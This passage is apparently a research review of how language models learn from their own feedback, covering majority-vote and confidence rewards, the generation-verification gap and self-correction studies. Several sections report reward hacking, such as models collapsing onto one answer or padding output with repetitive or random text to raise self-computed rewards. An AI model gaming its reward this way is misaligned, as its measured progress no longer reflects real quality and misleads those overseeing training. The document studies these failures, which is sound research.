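# Why self-generated feedback improves AI models in some domains and modalities but not others

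## How a model can learn from its own feedback

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually improve them using outside judgments of their outputs: people rank the answers, an answer key marks solutions right or wrong, or a stronger model grades them. With self-generated feedback, the model judges its own outputs instead, without human labels or a stronger model. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) motivate this approach by arguing that human supervision is expensive to scale and that, as models approach human level in some domains, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve them.

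The results so far are uneven. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had models criticize and rewrite their own outputs, and found large gains on dialogue but almost none on school mathematics. Results also differ between text and images, and between models given the same questions. Explaining these differences requires some detail on what the methods do.

### The loop

Most methods share a structure that *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides into generation, verification and update. The model first generates several outputs for the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. If they were identical, there would be nothing to choose between. A verifier, meaning whatever judges the outputs, then assesses each one.

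Using the feedback without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) takes less compute than training on it. Either the model receives its draft and the feedback as extra text and writes a new version, or a program returns the output that the verifier scored highest. Any improvement applies only to that prompt.

The other option changes the model's weights, so that the improvement carries over to new prompts. In fine-tuning, a program keeps the outputs that score above some threshold and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common algorithm called GRPO throughout. GRPO scores each output relative to the others for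 the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

A small example shows how this works without an answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a majority-vote reward for an output $y$ as

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}],$$

which is 1 if the output's final answer matches the most frequent answer in the group and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model samples eight solutions to a problem and five of them end in 42. The average reward is 0.625, so after the rescaling each of those five gets about +0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29. The next update makes 42 more likely. Had all eight agreed, every rescaled reward would be zero and the problem would teach the model nothing. The correct answer appears nowhere in the calculation.

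That last fact allows reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A model that answered 0 to every problem would collect the full majority-vote reward. Rahman and colleagues saw something close to this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model training on science questions. It improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

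To tell whether training has given a model new abilities or only made it more consistent, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in one sample has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@32 unchanged, the model could probably already produce the solutions before training. Pass@k is a poor guide on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of finding the correct answer within 16 samples.

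### From answer keys to self-judgment

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is a clear precursor of this loop. It started with GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model), a handful of worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers. For each question, the model wrote a rationale (a step-by-step argument) and a final answer. A program kept the rationales that led to correct answers and fine-tuned the original model on them. The resulting model was then used for the next round.

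This process stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failures contribute no training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. The model sees the correct answer as a hint, writes an argument that leads to it, and trains on that argument with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, STaR with rationalization reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model thirty times larger reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, against 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers.

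STaR trains a model on data the model wrote itself, but it filters that data with an answer key, so the feedback is not strictly self-generated. The filter checks only the final answer, so on a five-option test a random guess has a one-in-five chance of passing, however bad the reasoning behind it. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

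They also suggested replacing the answer key with the majority vote of several sampled solutions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which had shown that such voting makes answers more accurate, likewise proposed using it to produce fine-tuning data. By the end of that year, a survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), cited a follow-up to STaR that relied on agreement among samples and needed no labels. Self-Refine (2023) used written criticism instead of votes and required no training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model answer prompts, score its own answers from 0 to 5, and train on pairs of its best and worst answers over successive rounds. Their model started from human-written seed data and improved little in mathematics and logic.

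The signals now in use fall into a few kinds:

- Agreement: the most common answer among several samples counts as correct.
- Confidence: the reward comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, so sharply peaked predictions earn more.
- Scores: the model reads an output against a written rubric and returns a number.
- Written critiques: the model lists an output's faults in words, and the list guides a rewrite.
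- Self-written tests: the model writes test cases for its own code, and a computer runs the code against them.
- Reading its own picture: a model that both makes and interprets images generates a picture, then answers questions about whether the picture matches the request.

Some signals suit only certain tasks. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that agreement needs answers that a program can extract and compare. Mathematics has such answers, but most open-ended tasks do not.

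### How much of the feedback is the model's own

The word "self" covers three arrangements in this literature. In the strict one, the same weights generate the output and judge it. In a looser one, a different model judges the output. This is common in image and video work, where a generator makes the picture and a separate vision-language model (one that takes images or video and text as input and answers in text) scores it. In the third, a program or an instrument judges the output by running code, checking a formal proof or taking a physical measurement. Only the third is an external check, a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgment. Tests written by the model are only partly external, because the computer runs the code but the model chose what to test.

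When a model trains on its own flawed judgments, answer quality can fall much further if the judge shares the weights being trained than if it stays frozen. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's, which they treated as correct. For Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task, the agreement was 84.8%. They then flipped some of the verdicts to lower it to 72.1% and compared a training run in which the judge shared the weights being trained with one in which the judge stayed frozen. The first update was the same in both runs. By the third round, answer quality had dropped a further 12.8 points with the shared judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When they lowered agreement to 17.0%, the further drops were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage therefore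 came from the judge getting worse along with the model's answers. These results cover one model on one task, with GPT-5 standing in for the truth, so the exact sizes may not carry over.

A separate judge can also make self-improvement look more effective than it is. Song and colleagues paired generators with verifiers of different strengths and found that, for a fixed generator, a more capable verifier gave a larger gain from filtering. A weak image generator that improves under a strong vision-language judge may therefore be receiving ordinary supervision from a stronger model.

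Papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "external" inconsistently. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reserves "intrinsic" for feedback that rests only on the model's current knowledge. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts feedback from people, other models and tools as external. A paper by He and colleagues puts compilers and proof checkers under "external rewards", but its own experiment under that heading relies on the model's judgment of its own work. The model writes an arithmetic expression meant to equal a target number, and the same model, given a checking prompt, decides whether it does, which is easy to check.

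### What a fair test needs

If a model's score goes up after it reviews its own answers, good self-assessment is one possible cause, but there are several less interesting ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al.) reviewed the research on self-correction and found that many studies had not ruled out the other causes.

The most misleading practice is using the answer key to decide when to stop. In some early experiments, a program checked each answer against the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reran this setup with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, and accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, it fell to 38.1% after one round. The first result proves little, because guessing would do almost as well. With five options and two retries, a program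 that crossed out each wrong option and guessed among the rest would fix half of the errors and reach 87.9%.

Extra computation is another confounder. Reviewing an answer means generating more text, and a model could instead use that computation to sample more answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues tested a debate method in which three copies of a model comment on one another's solutions. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate used nine responses and scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%, so debate did better than a single response but worse than voting with the same number of responses.

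Self-correction also has to be compared with a serious first attempt. One of the Self-Refine tasks asks for text that includes a long list of given concepts, and its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

In training studies, a higher score may also reflect better answer formatting. Benchmarks usually rely on a program, the extractor, that looks for the final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, so a model that learns to put its answers there will score higher without solving anything new. One way to check for this is to train a comparison model on format alone, as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) does for a confidence reward. Rewarding only correct format raised one model's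 score from 20.6% to 28.2% on one of the benchmarks, although the confidence reward generally raised scores more. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) instead varies the extractor and the prompt. It scores models before and after reinforcement learning with several extractors, some of which read only the last box while others also accept a letter in the running text, and with prompts that do or do not ask for a box. If a gain shrinks when the extractor is more lenient or when the prompt already asks for a box, at least part of the gain came from format.

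### Three candidate explanations

Domain alone cannot explain which models benefit from their own feedback. When Rahman and colleagues trained several models with majority-vote rewards, only the math-specialized models improved, and they improved on science questions as well as math. An explanation has to account for how well a model suits a task, and three possible explanations seem worth testing.

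The simplest explanation is that feedback helps to the extent that the verifier's verdicts are right. If so, a more accurate verifier should produce a larger gain in any domain, with the generator and the training recipe held fixed. It would count against this view if a model improved on mostly wrong verdicts or stagnated on mostly right ones.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts may be the wrong thing to measure. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and approves everything it writes, its verdicts are right 90% of the time but useless, because they never separate good answers from bad ones. The second candidate is therefore the generation-verification gap, the gain in average quality from keeping or upweighting the outputs that the verifier rates higher. If this view is right, the gap before training should predict the benefit from training. It would count against this view if models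 with a wide gap regularly failed to improve, or if models with no gap improved.

The remaining candidate explanation, poor perceptual grounding, applies only to images and video, so it cannot explain why the same model improves its dialogue but not its mathematics. Perceptual grounding is the degree to which a model's judgments depend on what is in the picture rather than on what usually goes with the words. A poorly grounded model may report that the banana in a picture is yellow because bananas usually are. If poor grounding limits self-generated feedback, the feedback should fail most often where the model's verdicts barely change after someone swaps or blanks out the picture. This explanation differs from the first only if, of two equally accurate judges, the one whose verdicts depend more on the picture is the better teacher. If both teach equally well, poor grounding is just one more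 way for a checker to be weak.

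## The gap between generating an answer and checking it

The generation-verification gap is the improvement from favoring the outputs that a verifier rates higher. Researchers can measure it before they train a model on its own feedback.

### How to calculate it

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four of them are correct. A verifier accepts three of the four correct answers and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, an absolute gap of 20 points. The relative gap divides that gain by the 60 points the model originally needed to reach a perfect score, which gives one third.

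A verifier that accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones does not improve accuracy. If a model generates ten answers and four are correct, the verifier keeps two correct answers and three wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 40%.

For a single question, let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accuracy after filtering is the share of answers that are both correct and accepted, divided by the share accepted:

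$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Subtracting the original accuracy gives the absolute gap:

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The gap is positive only if the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. It is zero if the answers are all correct or all wrong, however good the verifier is. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$. In the example, this ratio is 2.25, which raises the odds from 4:6 to 9:6.

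Two equally accurate verifiers can have very different gaps. The verifier in the example is right about seven of the ten answers. A stricter one that accepts a single correct answer and rejects the other nine is also right about seven, but everything it keeps is correct, so its gap is 60 points. The drawback is that it discards most answers and may keep none on a harder question.

Song and colleagues define the gap more generally, so that it also covers numerical scores. Let $M$ stand for the model's original outputs, $M_V$ for the same outputs after weighting by the verifier $V$, and $J_x$ for average quality on prompt $x$, with $J_{\max}$ the best possible score. Then, averaging over prompts,

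$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x(M_V) - J_x(M)\big], \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(M_V) - J_x(M)}{J_{\max} - J_x(M)}\right].$$

They also identify three conditions for improvement: the model's outputs must vary in quality, the verifier must rate the better ones higher, and, if the filtered outputs become training data, the trained model must reproduce them faithfully. The gain from training is then at least the gap minus any quality lost in training.

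Training can also raise a model's score by more than the gap, as it did when Song and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-1.5 models for one round on filtered solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The extra gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format. Measuring the gap before training excludes this formatting gain.

### Mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

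Song and colleagues measured the gap on real tasks by sampling 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then judged each of its own answers once. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are a better guide to how the gap behaves than to what models can do now.

The researchers tried several ways of asking a model to judge an answer. In the quickest, the model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning, and the probability it assigns to "Correct" is the score. In others, the model writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The table gives accuracy and the absolute gap for the Qwen-2 models. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers used the one-word check and kept the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question. For Sudoku,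 they used a check with written reasoning.

| Model size | Math accuracy (%) | Math gap (points) | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | +3.4 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | +5.3 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | +4.7 | 29.1 | +0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7 | +2.4 | 41.5 | +0.3 | 8.8 | +17.0 |

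In mathematics, the gains were modest and depended on how the researchers asked for the verdict. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model lost 5.6 points with the one-word check but gained 1.8 with a written yes-or-no verdict. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points from the one-word check and less than a point from written verdicts, so Song and colleagues go too far when they conclude that very small models cannot improve themselves and list this one as an example.

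The relative gap in mathematics tended to grow with the computation used in a model's initial training, while the absolute gap did not. With written scores, the absolute gap was 2.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model and 2.5 points for the 72-billion-parameter one, while the relative gap rose from 6.9% to 15.0%. The larger model made fewer mistakes, so a similar absolute gain removed a larger share of them.

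The trivia test used 3,610 items from Natural Questions. The gap stayed below one point at every size of Qwen-2. No model in the other families did better, and some lost accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that lacks the fact can do neither. However, they report trivia results only for the one-word check, which was erratic in mathematics.

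The Sudoku test used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, from 8.8% to 25.8%, and raised that of Llama-3.1 70B by 5.5 points. Most other models gained little or nothing, including some of similar size. Llama-3 70B, for example, lost 0.8 points.

When a different model did the checking, the gap depended on both models' abilities. For a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable. A stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Using a small model to check a larger one sometimes produced no gain.

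### Checking by newer models

Better models are not necessarily more useful judges of their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and had each verifier reason in writing before giving its verdict. Models that were better at solving problems also gave more accurate verdicts, but they gained no more from checking their own answers. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. The same models were much more useful when they checked answers from models in other families.

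This is evidence that accurate verdicts are not enough. One likely reason is that strong models tend to approve their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of those from other model families. Models also accepted a larger share of wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the ones they were judging.

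A second possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, so a separate check may catch few additional errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is only a correlation, and such phrases do not prove that a useful check took place.

The difference between tasks mostly remained. Gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge, although self-checking added little on any of these tasks. These findings come from a more careful form of checking and support the trivia result.

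Lu and colleagues use a slightly different measure from the per-question gap. They subtract the model's overall accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are correct across a whole data set. This measure can overstate the benefit. Suppose a model always gets question A right and question B wrong, and a verifier accepts every answer to A and none to B. The measure shows a 50-point gain, but the model still cannot answer B. In practice, the measure tracked the gains from resampling up to ten times, so it seems adequate for comparing verifiers.

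### Why easy checking in theory may be hard for a model

The Sudoku result looks odd at first because Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. Solving Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard, so no known program solves every puzzle in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the grid's size. A program can check a finished grid within that limit by confirming that the starting clues are unchanged and that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

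But this theory describes how the best available program performs as puzzles grow, and the experiment used a language model on tiny puzzles. A program can solve a 4-by-4 Sudoku almost instantly by trial and error, so the theory predicts little about puzzles that small. The model has to check four rows, four columns and four boxes by writing out text, and one mistake can make its verdict wrong. A short checking procedure therefore helps only if the model can follow it reliably.

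Low accuracy also limits what filtering can achieve. Qwen-2 0.5B solved 0.66% of the puzzles, and a verifier as good as the one in the worked example would have raised that only to about 1.5%. The model's measured gap was slightly negative, so its verdicts were also uninformative. If all the puzzles are treated as one pool, Qwen-2 72B's jump to 25.8% implies that it accepted correct grids at roughly 3.6 times the rate of wrong ones.

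Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included people checking mathematics but rarely included anyone checking a Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing their results and did not test it. Later work supports the broader point that checking is partly a separate skill. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models only to generate answers did not improve their ability to judge those answers to match, while training them only to judge their own solutions improved their answers, often by as much as training on generation. The gap therefore depends on a model's training as well as on the task.

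### Three kinds of gap

Researchers use the same name for several differences between producing and judging. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. A model may fail to name a country's capital but accept the right city when a user suggests it.
- A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as with large Sudoku puzzles.
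- An aesthetic gap is the difference between producing good work and recognizing it. A model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it, and there is no objective answer to check the preference against.

The researchers studied the gap between generating and checking facts. They invented 150 facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on ten differently worded sentences per fact. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept the true answer, and reject a false one.

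Every model learned to recognize the facts before it could recall them. For a while, each model judged statements well above chance but almost never produced the answer itself. This gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, did not show when recognition was ahead of recall.

Recognition also lasted longer than recall when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

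In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Nothing in the new training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. This matters most when a user suggests an outdated answer, and less when a model filters its own guesses, because after the retraining it has almost stopped producing the old answer.

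Similar patterns appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship models at the time. Davidson and colleagues asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The largest GPT 5.4 model gave the right answer 45% of the time and judged statements correctly 73% of the time. For the largest Gemini 3 model, the figures were 65% and 83%. Having the models reason longer barely changed recall. The models also had some trouble rejecting outdated facts. On questions about weekly music charts, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

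Song and colleagues measure the gap by comparing the accuracy of answers before and after filtering. The difference between 45% and 73% is a different measure, because Davidson and colleagues compare the accuracy of answers with the accuracy of verdicts. Random guessing gets half of the verdicts right without improving any answers, so subtracting one accuracy from the other can be misleading. For example, the smallest GPT 5.4 model recalled none of the facts and judged 39% of statements correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet the subtraction gives it a 39-point gap.

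### Recognizing an answer and sorting one's own guesses

The results still seem to conflict. Models recognize facts that they cannot recall, but checking their own trivia answers hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia facts were common enough in training for the models to recall them as well as they recognize them. That may be true of the questions the models answered correctly. But the Qwen-2 models got between 59% and 93% of the questions wrong, so they failed to recall most of the answers. The explanation works only if they also could not recognize the answers to nearly all the questions they got wrong. That is possible, but it would be surprising for models of such different sizes.

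A better explanation is that the two experiments involve different tasks. In the recognition tests, a researcher supplies the correct answer and the model only has to accept it. When a model filters its own guesses, the correct answer may not be among them. The wrong guesses are also harder to reject because the model itself found them plausible.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that models find wrong guesses hard to reject. The researchers had models sample several answers and then choose the best. In all but two tests across mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following, the models' choices were not significantly better than picking an answer at random. On the trivia questions, GPT-4-turbo scored 80.1% by choosing and 79.9% by random picking. The researchers then replaced the wrong candidates with correct answers to other questions,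 which are much easier to rule out, and choosing beat random picking by a wide margin. The correct answer was available no more often than before, so the improvement must have come from the easier alternatives.

Their mathematics results challenge Song and colleagues less than they seem to. One model's gain of 2.2 points on 1,319 problems was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed gains of the size that the earlier experiment found.

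The other obstacle is that the model may not generate any correct answer for a verifier to select. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. Their verifier, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, relied on more than self-generated feedback because they trained it on answers labeled right or wrong.

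Taking the most probable next token at each step, with no selection among samples, gave 21.2% accuracy. Letting the classifier choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the true answer wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%, so the classifier could often recognize an answer that the model had never produced. A perfect verifier choosing only among the model's own samples would have scored 44.3%. The samples therefore included many correct answers that the classifier ranked below wrong ones, although Gekhman and colleagues point out that some may have been lucky guesses.

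These figures also show that the gap on factual questions is not always close to zero. A randomly chosen sample was correct only 13.3% of the time, so the classifier produced a gap of about 10 points by Song and colleagues' definition. Most of that gain did not require a trained verifier, since the most common answer was correct 22.0% of the time.

The same distinction affects how much we can infer from the recognition scores of current models. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. With these numbers, the formula gives an accuracy of 87% after filtering. But that assumes the model would reject its own wrong guesses as readily as it rejects randomly altered scores. It also assumes that every game produces a mixture of right and wrong guesses. Filtering cannot help if the model always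 gets the same half of the games right and the other half wrong.

Davidson and colleagues propose a measure for this situation, in which the model judges its own guesses. They report no values for it and leave self-improvement methods to future work, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. In the notation used above, the measure for a single sampled answer is

$$\Delta = pt + (1-p)(1-f) - p,$$

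which is the accuracy of the verdicts, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong, minus the accuracy of the answers.

Even if they had reported values, a positive result would not show that filtering helps. The uninformative verifier from the start of this section, which accepts half of all answers, scores +10 points when 40% of the answers are correct. If all ten guesses are wrong and the verifier rejects every one, the measure reaches its maximum of 100 points even though filtering leaves no answers.

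A more direct test would use the invented facts at the stage when a model can recognize them but rarely recall them. Researchers could sample many answers to each question, have the model filter them, and compare accuracy before and after filtering. If missing answers are the main obstacle, filtering should add almost nothing at first and start to help once correct answers appear in the samples. If it still doesn't help then, the more likely obstacle is that the model rates its own wrong guesses too highly.

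## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Majority-vote and confidence rewards are both intrinsic rewards, computed entirely from the model's own outputs and probabilities.

### Training on the majority vote

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without giving them the answers. At each training step, the model samples 64 solutions to a question, and their most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the solutions, rewarding those whose final answer matches the label. The updated model's solutions determine the next vote, so a question's label can change during training.

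This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Models from other families mostly gained less.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap should be much larger if difficulty was the main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cutoff at 3,072, so many may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When Zuo and colleagues trained the model on each difficulty level separately, the average length on the easiest problems fell to 624 tokens and accuracy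 rose to 71.2%, compared with only 39.2% on the hardest.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* applies almost the same method, called Self-Rewarded Training, to ordinary training sets. At each step, the method samples 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and uses all of them for both the vote and the update. The researchers tested the model on competitions left out of training. With two of the three training sets, training on the voted answers worked as well as training on the real answers and roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

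The remaining set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model responded to almost every problem with what looked like random text followed by the same final answer, which earns the full reward.

### Confidence rewards and their loopholes

Unlike voting, confidence rewards do not need final answers that a program can compare. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position $t$, and $\pi_t(y_t)$ is the probability of $y_t$, the token it wrote there.

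| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Distributions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Little uncertainty at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Tokens that were likely on average |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | A response that was likely as a whole |

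Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another. $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with these rewards, several of the failures followed directly from the formulas. Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward most quickly by writing less.

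He and colleagues suggest that averaging over the length would probably correct this bias. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level reward in the table, and a model can increase it by repeating itself. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and then repeats a phrase for 900 more tokens at 0.999 each. The geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, although the response is worse. Both entropy rewards did lead to repetitive text.

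Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly. Majority voting compares only final answers, so padding or cutting the text does not by itself increase the reward. Self-certainty was unusually stable under many settings but improved the model less.

### Why the rewards amplify what the model already prefers

These rewards have a common effect, called sharpening: they move probability toward outputs the model already favors. He and colleagues derive it for the majority vote from a standard objective in reinforcement learning,

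$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which pays the model $\pi$ for reward and charges it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how expensive moving is. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. Every solution that ends in the majority answer is therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and every other solution by 1, before the division by $Z$. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

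$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that factor is 2, the majority answer is 42 with a 40% share, and the correct answer is 37 with a 35% share. If each updated model becomes the reference for the next update, the share of 42 rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the share of 37 falls to 25%, 16% and then 9%. The share of 42 would grow by the same amounts if 42 were correct.

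The vote multiplies the odds of a popular answer in the same way that filtering with a good verifier multiplies the odds of a correct one. Voting therefore helps only where popular answers tend to be correct.

He and colleagues then prove that repeated updates push the majority answer's share toward 100%. The main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step, but these two assumptions are not enough to guarantee the result. For example, a share that goes from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, with each increase half the size of the last, rises forever but never reaches 60%.

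The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. Each real update must cover at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the ideal share $p^*$. One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the result survives. Writing $\alpha$ for $e^{1/\beta}$ and $p_0$ for the starting share, the correct bound is

$$1-p_{k+1} \le \left(1-\eta_{\min}\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}\right)(1-p_k).$$

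The share still missing from 100% therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

Both assumptions held in a small test. He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps they had 98.5% to 99.8%, and none had lost its lead. A slight initial preference can therefore quickly become near certainty.

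### What sharpening can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism*, ask why sharpening should help, given that a model cannot create information it does not have. They argue that sharpening trains the model to produce on the first try the response it scores highest, which might otherwise take many samples to find.

How well this works depends on coverage, which means how likely the original model is to produce its own top-scoring response. If the probability is 1%, a batch of 300 samples will include that response 95% of the time. If it is one in a million, the same batch will almost always miss it. Huang, Block and colleagues summarize the difficulty as

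$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the original model and $y^*(x)$ is its top-scoring response to prompt $x$. A small value means good coverage.

With good coverage, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples is close to the best that any method can do in the worst case. Reinforcement learning can in principle work with less coverage, because the model it samples from changes during training and may come to produce responses that the original model almost never did. These guarantees concern the response that the model scores highest, which may or may not be correct, depending on the model and the task.

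### Rise and collapse

If the theorem held for every problem separately, training would end with the model giving its original majority answer to each problem. Its accuracy would then equal that of a majority vote by the original model. This would usually be an improvement, and the training would not lead to collapse.

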